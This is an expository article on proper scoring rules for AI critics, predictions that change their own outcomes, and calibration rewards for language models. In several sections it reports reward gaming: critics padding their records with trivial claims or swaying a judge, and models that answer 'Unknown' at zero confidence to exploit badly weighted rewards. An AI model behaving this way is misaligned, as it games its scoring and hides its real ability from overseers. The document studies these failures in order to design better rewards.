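# Proper scoring rules for AI critics and the problem of predictions that change their own outcome

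## AI critics and the scoring of probability claims

An AI critic is an AI system tasked with finding and reporting what may go wrong with another system's plan or output. It reports to an operator, the person or institution that reads the objections, decides what to do, and decides how to reward the critic. If the critic states its objections as probabilities, the operator can grade them once the outcome is known. To do this, the operator uses a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and the observed outcome into a reward. Statisticians have known since the 1950s how to design these formulas so that a forecaster does best by stating what it really believes. Their results hold for forecasts that don't affect the outcome. But a critic's warning is meant to change the outcome, and since about 2010 a small number of researchers have worked out what happens to scoring rules that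 reward honesty when a forecast does this.

### The critic's place among other roles

Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, includes critics in what he calls the open agency model. He contrasts it with an older picture from the AI safety literature, in which one powerful agent pursues its own goals by making and carrying out plans that nobody else can read. In an open agency, generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce many different plans, most of which are discarded. Diverse critics help select among the rest. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors watch the results and prompt revisions. Drexler thinks this suits jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, where planning, deciding and auditing are already separate tasks. He accepts a single agent for driving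 a car or playing a board game.

Drexler's model describes roles, and any system could fill them. One large model might write a plan and later criticize it. Drexler points out that a system assigned one role can still be competent at the others. He based part of his case on the premise that language models are not goal-seeking agents. That premise has weakened now that developers routinely run them as agents, but the division of roles does not depend on it. Dividing the roles is useful in practice because one party has to write out the plan for another to read. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that are poorly explained.

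He does not say how to tell a good critic from a bad one, or what to reward it for. This gap matters because a critic is easy to reward badly. If it is rewarded for each objection, it will object to everything, and if it is rewarded when the operator agrees, it has an incentive to repeat what the operator already suspects. Scoring the critic's stated probabilities against events is attractive because the score does not depend on the number of objections or the operator's opinion.

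Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new system. A planning model writes the migration plan, and an AI critic reads it and states a 30% probability of data loss within 30 days if the company follows the plan as written. The operator (the head of infrastructure, for example) can then go ahead with the migration, change it, perhaps by taking a full backup first, or hold it. The critic's statement is a risk claim, which is an objection stated as a probability that a defined event will occur under stated conditions by a stated date. Turning a vague worry into a risk claim takes work, but someone can then check the database after 30 days and record a 1 if data was lost and a 0 if it was not.

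### Proper and improper rules

Write *r* for the probability that the critic states and *y* for the outcome, 1 or 0. The two rules that matter most are these:

- Brier score: −(*r* − *y*)²
- Logarithmic score: ln *r* if the event happens, ln(1 − *r*) if it does not

Higher is better for both scores, and a critic earns the best possible score, 0, by giving full probability to what then happens. The squared difference without the minus sign is the Brier loss, and the negative of the logarithmic score is the log loss. For losses, lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, but most recent papers treat them as penalties, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Some authors also sum the squared differences over both outcomes, "loss" and "no loss",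 which doubles every Brier figure and changes nothing else.

Waghmare and Ziegel mention that two public forecasting platforms use these rules: Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) observe that developers train large language models on cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

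Let *p* be the probability that the critic believes, and let *S*(*r*, *p*) be the score it expects from stating *r*. A scoring rule is proper if *S*(*p*, *p*) ≥ *S*(*r*, *p*) for every *r* and *p*, so that no other statement beats the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The rule that Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. It gives 1 if the outcome that the forecaster called more likely happens and 0 otherwise. A critic that believes 30% expects a score of 0.7 whether it says 30%, 3% or 49%, so the operator learns only that the critic thinks data loss is less likely than not.

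Suppose the true risk of the migration is 0.30 and the critic estimates it correctly. If the critic reports 0.30, then with probability 0.3 data go missing and the Brier loss is 0.7² = 0.49, and with probability 0.7 nothing happens and the loss is 0.3² = 0.09. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If the critic understates the risk as 0.10, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. The table adds the log loss, two more reported probabilities and a rule whose loss is the absolute difference between *r* and *y*.

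| Stated probability (true risk 0.30) | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

Under the Brier and logarithmic rules, the honest statement has the lowest expected loss. For the Brier rule, this holds for every *p*, because the expected loss *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² has slope 2(*r* − *p*) in *r*, which is zero only at *r* = *p*.

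Absolute error fails, although it looks just as reasonable. If the true risk is *p* and the critic reports *r*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*. For a risk of 0.30 this equals 0.30 + 0.40*r*, so the critic does best by reporting 0. For a risk of 0.70 it would do best by reporting 1. An operator who scored critics this way would get only these two extreme reports, and would be told that a migration with a three-in-ten chance of losing customer records was safe. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the general version, the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For a yes-or-no event, that is 1 minus the absolute error. They call the linear score improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

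The logarithmic and Brier columns also differ for errors of the same size. Understating the risk by 0.20 and overstating it by 0.20 give the same Brier loss. Under the logarithmic rule, the understatement raises the loss above the honest minimum by almost twice as much as the overstatement does (0.154 against 0.082). If a critic gives an event a probability of 0 and it happens, the logarithmic loss is infinite and later forecasts can't offset it. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently however much data one collects, so the operator needs some idea of which mistakes do more harm when choosing a rule. There is a case for the logarithmic score when the risk is data loss, though its infinite penalty means one forecast can determine the whole average.

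Under a proper scoring rule, a critic expects its best score when it reports the probability it believes. In the worked case, that belief matches the true risk. A critic that believes the risk is 0.10 will report 0.10 and lose the extra 0.04 on average, without being dishonest. Properness also assumes that the forecaster tries to maximise its expected score and, if it is an AI system, that it has beliefs at all. Oesterheld and colleagues state the assumption about beliefs explicitly.

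### Error and unpredictability

Multiply out the expected Brier loss and regroup it, with *p* now standing for the true risk, and it falls into two pieces:

expected Brier loss = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first piece is the critic's error, which is zero when a well-informed critic reports honestly. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. In the migration case it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the honest critic's entire loss. The critic that said 0.10 lost a further 0.2² = 0.04. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that all proper scoring rules split this way, into what they call a divergence and an entropy. For the logarithmic score, the entropy is the one used in information theory.

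Honest critics therefore do not all score alike. An honest critic that knows the true risk of a migration has an expected Brier loss of 0.25 when that risk is 0.50, 0.0475 when it is 0.05, and less than 0.01 when it is 0.01. These gaps can outweigh real differences in quality. A critic that carelessly puts the risk of a routine migration at 0.20, when the true risk is 0.02, has an expected loss of 0.052. The careful critic that said 0.30 about the dangerous migration has an expected loss about four times as large.

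Gneiting and Raftery warn about this when they discuss comparisons between forecasters who faced different situations, and they describe the meteorologists' usual remedy, the skill score. This is the forecaster's average score minus the average score of a reference forecast, divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made on the reference. The skill score is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier score the advantage from shading one's forecasts fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, but an operator with a handful of migrations a year has too few forecasts for this to help much. It is safer to compare critics on the same plans.

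Nor would a cleverer formula make the preference for predictable events go away. Let *G*(*p*) be the score that an honest forecaster expects when the true probability is *p*; for the Brier score, *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*). Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical conditions, a rule for yes-or-no events is strictly proper exactly when *G* is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upward throughout, and the rule pays

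- *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*) if the event happens
- *G*(*r*) − *r* *G*′(*r*) if it does not

where *G*′ is the slope of the curve. Putting −*r*(1 − *r*) into these two lines gives back −(1 − *r*)² and −*r*², the Brier score. A curve that bends upward everywhere cannot be flat, and between 0 and 1 its highest point has to lie at one of the ends. So under any strictly proper rule an honest forecaster expects its best score on an event that is certain to happen or certain not to.

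In ordinary forecasting, the unpredictability term is harmless. It does not contain *r*, so it does not affect what the critic chooses to state. The term is harmless only as long as the critic does not influence *p*.

### Calibration is not enough

A single outcome is rarely enough to show that a probability was wrong. If the critic gives a 30% chance that data will go missing and they do, it may still have been right. People therefore often judge forecasters by calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 30% of the claims stated at 30% should come true.

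Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose that 10 of every 100 migrations at the company lose data. A critic that assigns 10% to every migration without reading the plans is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the operator decide which migrations to hold. A second critic reads the plans and assigns 40% to twenty migrations, of which eight lose data, and 2.5% to the other eighty, of which two do. It is also perfectly calibrated, and its forecasts show the operator which migrations are riskier. The second critic has a lower average Brier loss, 0.0675 compared with 0.09 for the first.

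The first critic lacks what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the degree to which forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes. They hold that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Their standard example of a calibrated forecast that often lacks sharpness is predicting the temperature in Seattle on the Fourth of July from the historical record for that date. Sharpness alone is no more useful than calibration alone, since a critic that assigns every claim a probability of 0 or 1 is as sharp as possible, even if it is often wrong.

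Checking calibration also requires many claims. In the example, twenty claims at 40% should produce eight losses on average, but a perfectly calibrated critic's count could fall anywhere from four to twelve by chance.

### The assumption McCarthy wrote down

The theory grew out of weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier wrote that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. Brier, who worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, proposed the quadratic rule now named after him. The logarithmic rule goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Leonard Savage used scoring rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery extended the characterisation of proper rules to general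 kinds of outcome in 2007. By then researchers had long used the rules to elicit probabilities from human experts. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) gives the central argument as being that an expert's probability should not depend on the reward system in force.

Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of properness to a paper of 1956 by John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that came. The payment has to make him report his actual probabilities, and McCarthy wanted more: it should also make him run the experiments that the client would have run, given what they cost. His solution was in effect to sell the weatherman the client's business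 and add a fair side bet on the weather. (He added, cheerfully enough, that the mathematician Gleason had found an error affecting the case of just two possible weathers, and that he himself had lost interest before understanding it.)

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes the fourth assumption listed in the 1956 paper, that neither the forecaster nor the party paying for the forecast can influence the predicted event. It adds that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, usually without saying so.

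Weather forecasters can safely assume that a forecast doesn't change the outcome. McCarthy's client does act on the forecast, and the letter defines *a*(*i*, *j*) as his payoff for taking action *i* in weather *j*. But his action affects only the payoff, since bringing in the harvest before a storm doesn't stop the storm.

A database operator can change the outcome that an AI critic predicts. If the critic puts the probability of data loss at 30% and the operator responds by adding a backup, rehearsing the switch on a copy or cancelling it, the probability is no longer 30%, and the operator will score the critic on an event that its own claim helped to prevent. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that imposes social distancing because Covid-19 infections are forecast to rise, after which they fail to rise. Public health forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting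 only a week or two ahead, before any new policy could take effect. A critic can't avoid it this way, because the operator wants its warnings in order to act on them before the thirty days are up.

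## Turning an objection into a claim that can be scored

An operator cannot score the statement "this migration may lose data", because it is consistent with both losing records and losing none. The Brier and logarithmic rules score a probability assigned to a yes-or-no event, so someone has to rewrite the objection in that form first.

### The parts of a risk claim

The rewriting settles four things. People would otherwise argue about them afterwards, when some of them have a stake in the answer.

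| Part | What the objection leaves open | What the claim states |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Does a record count as lost if staff restore it from a backup? | At least one customer record is missing or altered in the new database, even if staff later restore it |
| Condition | Which plan, and with what safeguards? | The company carries out version 3 of the plan unchanged |
| Date | By when? | Within 30 days of the switch |
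| Way of deciding | Who looks, and at what? | A script compares the new database with a frozen copy of the old one, allowing for logged changes |

With a number added, the claim is that if the company carries out version 3 unchanged, there is a 30% probability that within 30 days of the switch the script will find at least one customer record missing or altered. This is narrower than the original worry because a loss the script cannot detect counts as no loss. A critic that knows which losses the script would miss should lower its number to allow for them. The operator then has an honest forecast of the script's report, which is close to, but not the same as, a forecast of the harm. The claim also needs a rule for what happens if the company changes or drops the plan. The simplest rule is to void the claim, though that causes problems once the forecast influences the decision.

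A single objection often contains several claims. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) gives a set of prompts that work on one small point of a review at a time. For each point, a model estimates the probabilities of two named reactions a reader might have. It must keep these estimates separate from the severity of the issue and from whether the suspicion is true. In the next round, the model must copy the numbers unchanged so that the user's writing instructions cannot shift them. It makes sense to take the same precaution with a migration by having the critic commit to its probability before it learns which answer the operator wants.

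Some objections concern the present and can be settled immediately. In an example from *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026), an AI reviewer objects that a paper reports a safety score of 55.0% although its other figures imply at least 64.2%. Anyone can check this with one division. Anyone can also check a critic's claim that the migration plan copies only 40 of the 41 tables.

### Objections that do not fit

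"The plan feels rushed" can't be scored as written because it doesn't name an event. The operator could replace it with "the work will overrun the maintenance window by more than two hours", but this may miss what the critic had noticed, perhaps that nobody has rehearsed going back to the old system. "The company should not keep this much customer data in one place" is a value judgement, so no observation would settle it. "The new system will be hard to maintain in ten years" could be made precise, but the score would arrive too late to train or choose a critic.

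If the operator drops such objections and rewards only claims that a script can check within a month, the critic has no reason to look for slow harms or to ask whether the company should migrate at all. The operator can keep these objections in a separate, unscored list for people to read. If they were mixed into the scored record, a critic could improve its score by making claims that nobody can verify. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with planted defects, a scorer marks each claim as real, not real or unverifiable. The error rate is "not real" claims divided by all claims, so adding unverifiable claims would lower it. The study therefore also reports a second figure that counts unverifiable claims as failures.

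In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained an AI reviewer of machine-learning papers. They kept only objections about soundness, meaning whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, and left out how interesting or clear the paper is because they considered those questions more subjective. A language model rated 45.0% of 23,215 soundness objections as resting on wrong or doubtful premises. It rated only 27.1% as both having correct premises and raising at least a moderate concern about a main claim. Even soundness objections were hard to judge. When three human experts labelled 226 objections on the same criteria, their verdicts had an average correlation of only about 0.6.

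### Padding the record

A critic that chooses its own claims can improve its average score without becoming more useful. Suppose it adds nineteen claims to its 30% warning, such as "the migration script will write at least one line to its log", and honestly gives each a probability of 99.9%. Each added claim has an expected Brier loss of about 0.001, so the critic's average expected loss falls from 0.21 to about 0.011. This is possible because a proper rule rewards honest probabilities but doesn't reward choosing useful claims. Adding up the losses instead of averaging them creates a different problem. Brier loss is never negative, so a critic can get the best possible total by making no claims.

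Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) raise this difficulty about their own proposal in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, in which a model states its reasoning steps as claims with probabilities and is scored on them with a proper scoring rule once the outcomes are known. They tested whether scoring makes forecasts vague. In each of twelve rounds, a small model forecast 1,920 claims of the form "this program matches at least two of eight input–output pairs", and the researchers refitted it on the results. The forecasts' resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how far they usefully depart from the base rate, rose from 0.051 to 0.101. But the researchers chose the form of the claims, and they acknowledge that an agent choosing its own claims could still pick easy ones.

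The most direct remedy is for the operator to write a fixed list of questions before the critic sees the plan and to require a probability for each one. The critic then can't choose which questions to answer, but the list contains only the problems the operator thought of, and operators use critics partly to find problems they missed.

Scoring against a baseline leaves the critic free to propose claims. Let *b* be a baseline probability, for example the share of past migrations that lost data. The critic earns the baseline's Brier loss minus its own:

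gain = (*b* − *y*)² − (*r* − *y*)²

Suppose the baseline is 0.05 and the true risk is 0.30. The baseline's expected loss is 0.2725 and an honest critic's is 0.21, so the critic expects to gain 0.0625. In general, an honest critic's expected gain is (*p* − *b*)², and a trivial claim gains almost nothing if the baseline is sensible. Subtracting the baseline's loss keeps the rule proper because the critic cannot affect that loss, unlike dividing by it, as the meteorologists' skill score does.

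This remedy depends on who sets the baselines. If the operator carelessly enters 0.50 for the claim about the log file, the critic's expected gain from it is 0.249, four times its expected gain from the real warning. An honest critic's expected gain is also never negative, so it can split one risk into forty claims, one for each table, and be rewarded for each. Someone therefore has to merge duplicates, and it also helps to average within each plan before averaging across plans. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, one long file produced 29 of the 128 claims, so a plain average over claims would give that file almost a quarter of the weight.

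### Scoring silence

If the operator scores only the claims that the critic makes, missing a problem doesn't hurt the critic's score. A fixed list of questions solves this for the questions on it. For open-ended criticism, the operator can score silence as if the critic had stated a default probability. If the default is the baseline of 0.05, a critic that puts a risk at 0.30 but doesn't report it expects a score 0.0625 worse than if it had. Lowering the default to 0.01 raises that penalty to 0.084, but it also rewards the critic for reporting ordinary 5% risks, which gives the operator more to read.

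In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, the researchers decided before scoring to keep runs with no claims in the denominator when they counted the defects found. Seven runs made no claims. Ryu and colleagues penalize misses in the reward itself. Their reward is the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the critic's points that are good) and recall (the share of known good objections to the paper that the critic's points cover). A critic with 90% precision and 10% recall gets only 0.18, so it earns little by making only a few safe remarks.

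Measuring recall requires a list of the problems a critic could have found. In *PaperCritic* the list comes from human reviewers and another language model, so a good objection that all of them missed can raise precision but never recall. After a migration, the operator learns of a missed problem only if it causes visible trouble. Scoring the critic on a catch-all question, such as whether any other incident will require emergency work within 30 days, penalizes it for some of the problems missing from the list.

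### Rare and grave risks

Suppose the migration carries a small risk of destroying the only copy of the customer records. One critic puts the risk at 0.01 and another at 0.001. The difference could decide whether the company pays for a second copy, but it hardly affects the Brier score. Whichever critic is right, the other's expected loss is higher by only 0.009² = 0.000081. If the records are destroyed, their losses are 0.980 and 0.998.

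The logarithmic rule separates the two critics better. If the true risk is 0.01, stating 0.001 raises the expected penalty by 0.0141 nats (units of the natural logarithm). If the true risk is 0.001, stating 0.01 raises it by 0.0067. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a small model for fast routine decisions, trained on a mixture of the two rules, and cites the Brier score's bounded penalty for a rare confident error as an advantage. But if a critic's job is to look for disasters, its operator may most want to penalise those errors.

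The operator can also multiply each question's score by a severity weight. A weight of 1,000 turns the difference of 0.000081 into 0.081. The rule stays proper as long as the operator sets the weight in advance, because multiplying every possible score by the same positive number does not change which stated probability has the best expected score. The rule stops being proper if the weight depends on the outcome. For example, if the operator multiplies the Brier loss by ten only when the disaster happens, a critic that believes the risk is 0.01 gets its best expected score by stating 0.092.

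The critic's wording should not determine the weight either. When a reviewer gives no severity, the method in *What Makes a Good AI Review?* infers one from the text, and phrases such as "mathematically impossible" contributed to the "fatal" rating for the objection about the safety score. This is a reasonable way to describe a review, but using it in a reward would encourage the critic to use strong language.

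Weights cannot make up for missing data. If the true risk is 0.01, it takes about 210 migrations on average before the difference between the two critics' logarithmic scores reaches 3, which corresponds to odds of about twenty to one in favour of the better critic. A company with a handful of migrations a year will not reach that number alone. A large weight also increases the effect of luck. Under the weighted Brier rule, the better critic loses 980 points if one disaster occurs, far more than it could lose through years of poor forecasts on ordinary questions.

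### Who decides whether the claim came true

A script can check whether records are missing, but a claim that "the security team will find the new access rules inadequate" needs a judge, either a person or another model. A proper scoring rule then rewards an honest forecast of the judge's verdict, so a critic that can sway the judge can raise its score without being right about the plan.

Reddy M and Karmakar measured how accurately language-model judges rate programs without running them. A generator wrote several programs for each problem, the judge picked the one it rated highest, and unit tests measured how good the choice was. On a set of short Python problems, the weaker judge's soundness (roughly, how close its choices came to a perfect judge's) fell from 0.835 with two candidates to 0.729 with 32, although no model was trying to deceive it. The researchers also identified the program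 that the judge overrated most for each problem. The judge scored these programs 0.527 higher than the tests did, on a scale from 0 to 1. These programs were chosen because they had the largest overrating among 32 candidates, but training that reinforces whatever a judge rates highly selects for the same errors. Their test of deliberate deception provided little evidence, because the model instructed to write subtly wrong code wrote mostly correct code.

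*Nature*-family journals provide harder cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares an AI judge of review comments with expert scientists. The judge was too lenient on criticisms written by AI and stricter on those written by people. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other. On a paper about a blazar, a type of active galaxy, the two experts disagreed about one criticism that the AI judge confidently called incorrect after a narrow factual check.

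The operator can reduce this influence by naming the judge and the admissible evidence in advance, and by hiding the critic's argument and probability from the judge. But without the critic's explanation, the judge may miss a real flaw. The operator can also ask for objections that point to something checkable. *AppliedScientist* (2026) examines 17 objections to the novelty of a paper's idea that remained after an AI reviewer's final round. Fourteen cited specific earlier work, and a manual check found that all 23 cited papers existed and supported the objections.

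### How developers have rewarded critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained early critics without a reward, by having them imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries. To test the models, the researchers had some people write summaries with a deliberate flaw and asked others to find the problems. Reviewers who saw the model's suggestions found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone. The share of their critiques that were valid hardly changed (71% with help and 73% without), but assisted reviewers wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose roughly in proportion. The models were also trained to give a probability that an answer had a flaw, but the targets were yes-or-no labels from people.

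*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward based on human ratings. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and ranked several critiques of it. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the critic, CriticGPT, trained against that model. Because the bugs were planted, the raters could tell when a critique missed one. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did, but it invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more problems. The researchers could adjust this balance with a bonus for length, but did not know which setting was best. The critic also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

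The same team used the logarithmic rule to train separate classifiers to output the probability that someone had tampered with a piece of code. The classifiers' scores poorly predicted the critics' performance. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. An operator who scores only a model's probability may therefore miss some bugs that the same kind of model can describe in a written critique.

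Much later work still relies on human or AI judgement. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic of answers about images and videos to imitate human comments that another model has expanded, and fits the critic's scores to human preferences. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares rewarding a critic for the quality of its critique, for the improvement after revision, and for both, with a language model as the judge in each case. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques to make a model's confidence in its own answers more accurate, but does not score the critic. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies proper scoring rules directly to a model's confidence in its own answers.

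Other critics are also rewarded by comparison with known answers, but not under a strictly proper rule. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), the critic gives a yes-or-no verdict on a coding agent's work and receives +1 if the verdict matches the unit tests and −1 otherwise, which is the zero-one score on a different scale. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), this kind of reward should make a model overconfident.

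In *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a critic grades another model's answers 0, 1 or 2 on the task of detecting sarcasm in posts that combine an image and text. If the grade is *s*, the critic receives *s* − 1 when the answer is right and 1 − *s* when it is wrong. A critic that assigns probability *q* to the answer being right has an expected reward of (*s* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which is highest with a grade of 2 when *q* is above one half and a grade of 0 when it is below. The middle grade never has a higher expected reward, so this rule, like absolute error, favors extreme grades even when the critic is unsure. The critic also gains a point if its feedback turns a wrong answer into a right one and loses a point if a changed answer is wrong. This second reward can score the effect of the feedback because the correct label is known, so the answers before and after the revision can both be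 checked. An operator who changes a migration plan can't make that comparison, because they do not find out what the old plan would have done.

*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) is the closest match to scoring risk claims. It trains a coding model and a critic together. The critic reads a program, writes a short diagnosis and gives a probability that the program will pass its unit tests. Its training loss is mainly the log loss on the test result. On validation programs, its Brier loss was 0.137, against 0.246 for a critic that was only prompted, which is barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. How good 0.137 is depends on how many programs pass, because always predicting the overall pass rate would give a loss of 0.25 if half of them passed and 0.16 if a fifth did.

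Cao and He add a term that penalises the critic unless it rates a passing program at least 0.2 above a failing one. This makes the complete loss improper. If the critic believes that two programs will pass with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55, the term pushes it to state numbers further apart. But removing the term lowered the coding model's average pass rate from 48.3% to 46.3%.

ExecuCritic scores a critic's stated probabilities against observed outcomes. But the program is already written when the critic reads it, and the tests run immediately, so the critic's probability cannot affect whether the program passes. None of these training methods scores a critic's probabilities against later events, such as data loss in the 30 days after a migration.

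## What happens when language models are trained on proper scores

Researchers have mostly used proper scores to train language models to state their confidence in their own answers and to forecast news events. Neither task is criticism, but a critic trained on proper scores of its risk claims would have the same incentives. Researchers usually use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs, a formula scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

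### Correctness minus the Brier loss

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess costs nothing under this reward, and neither does false confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes a replacement called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes an answer, then an analysis of where it may have gone wrong, then a probability *r* that the answer is right. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

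reward = *y* − (*r* − *y*)²

An answer given with full confidence earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 earns 0. This seems to leave a loophole, because a model that is unsure of its answer could write nonsense, state that the answer is certainly wrong, and avoid a penalty.

The paper's theorem shows that this does not increase the expected reward. For any given answer, the model does best by stating the true probability *p* that the answer is right, because the Brier score is proper and the added *y* does not depend on *r*. When *r* = *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is above 0 for any answer with some chance of being right and highest for the answer most likely to be right.

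The logarithmic score does not have this second property. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and honestly states 30%, it earns 0.09 on average under the Brier version. With log loss instead, it earns 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, so it does better by giving a nonsense answer with a stated probability of 0, which earns 0. The paper's general condition is that the penalty for stating *p* when the answer is right must not exceed the penalty for stating *p* when it is wrong by more than the bonus for a right answer. For the Brier loss the difference is 1 − 2*p*, which is never more than 1. For the log loss it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so no finite bonus is large enough for every answer.

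A small experiment confirmed this. The model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to guess the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. After training on 10,000 examples with the logarithmic version, the model almost always answered −1 and gave that answer a probability of 0, so its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier version, accuracy reached 34.4%.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers deleted one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often be unsure. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and the share of answers that were right. On HotpotQA, training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration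 error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy and an error of 0.03. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the error was 0.26 with correctness alone and 0.10 with RLCR, and accuracy was almost the same.

The gains were smaller on unfamiliar material. Across six other question sets, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.40 for the untrained model. An error of 21 percentage points is still large, and the model sometimes gave high probabilities to contradictory answers. A critic trained on past database migrations will probably give less reliable probabilities on a new kind of system.

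The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. When the researchers told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a probability, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. They also trained a second model, on log loss, to rate the first one's answers. This second model is closer to an AI critic, and its calibration errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere were nearly as low as RLCR's.

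### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A bounded penalty can still reward wrong answers if its weight is too large. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for rewards that are already proper. At the lowest possible confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Under the RLCR reward both earn 0, so it only just passes. If the Brier loss counts double, a right answer with a stated probability of 0 earns −1, while a wrong one still earns 0. Any answer with less than an even chance of being right then has a negative expected reward, so the model does better by writing nonsense and stating a probability of 0.

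Tan and colleagues trained three small models and found that this happens in practice. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest Qwen model, with three billion parameters, on a version of HotpotQA from which they randomly removed two passages per question. Questions are harder when the answer depends on a removed passage.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
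| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled Brier loss, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Some of its answers were just "Unknown" with a probability of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss this, since overall accuracy may rise during training even as the model stops attempting some questions. For a critic, those could be the questions about the risks that are hardest to assess.

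The doubled Brier loss barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. *Beyond Binary Rewards* had found no collapse with the logarithmic version, and its larger model reached 59.5% accuracy after training on HotpotQA. It measured this accuracy on questions with all the necessary paragraphs present, where the incentive to give up is weakest, so the two results may be compatible.

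Reducing the weight of the log loss to about 0.19 restored normal accuracy. At that weight, a nonsense answer scores higher on average than the model's best answer only when the best answer has less than about a 1.3% chance of being right. Preventing the model from stating probabilities below 1 in 203 removes the incentive to answer with nonsense altogether.

Developers can also leave the answer out of the training. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and others presented *Rewarding Doubt* at ICLR 2026. According to Tan and colleagues, it rewards only the stated probability, using a logarithmic score with its extreme values cut off. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested two adaptations of this approach with the Brier score, starting from a model already trained for correctness. Accuracy fell to zero when the training covered everything the model wrote. It stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08,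 when the training covered only the analysis and the probability. A correctness bonus is therefore unnecessary if the training cannot change the answer, although RLCR was better calibrated.

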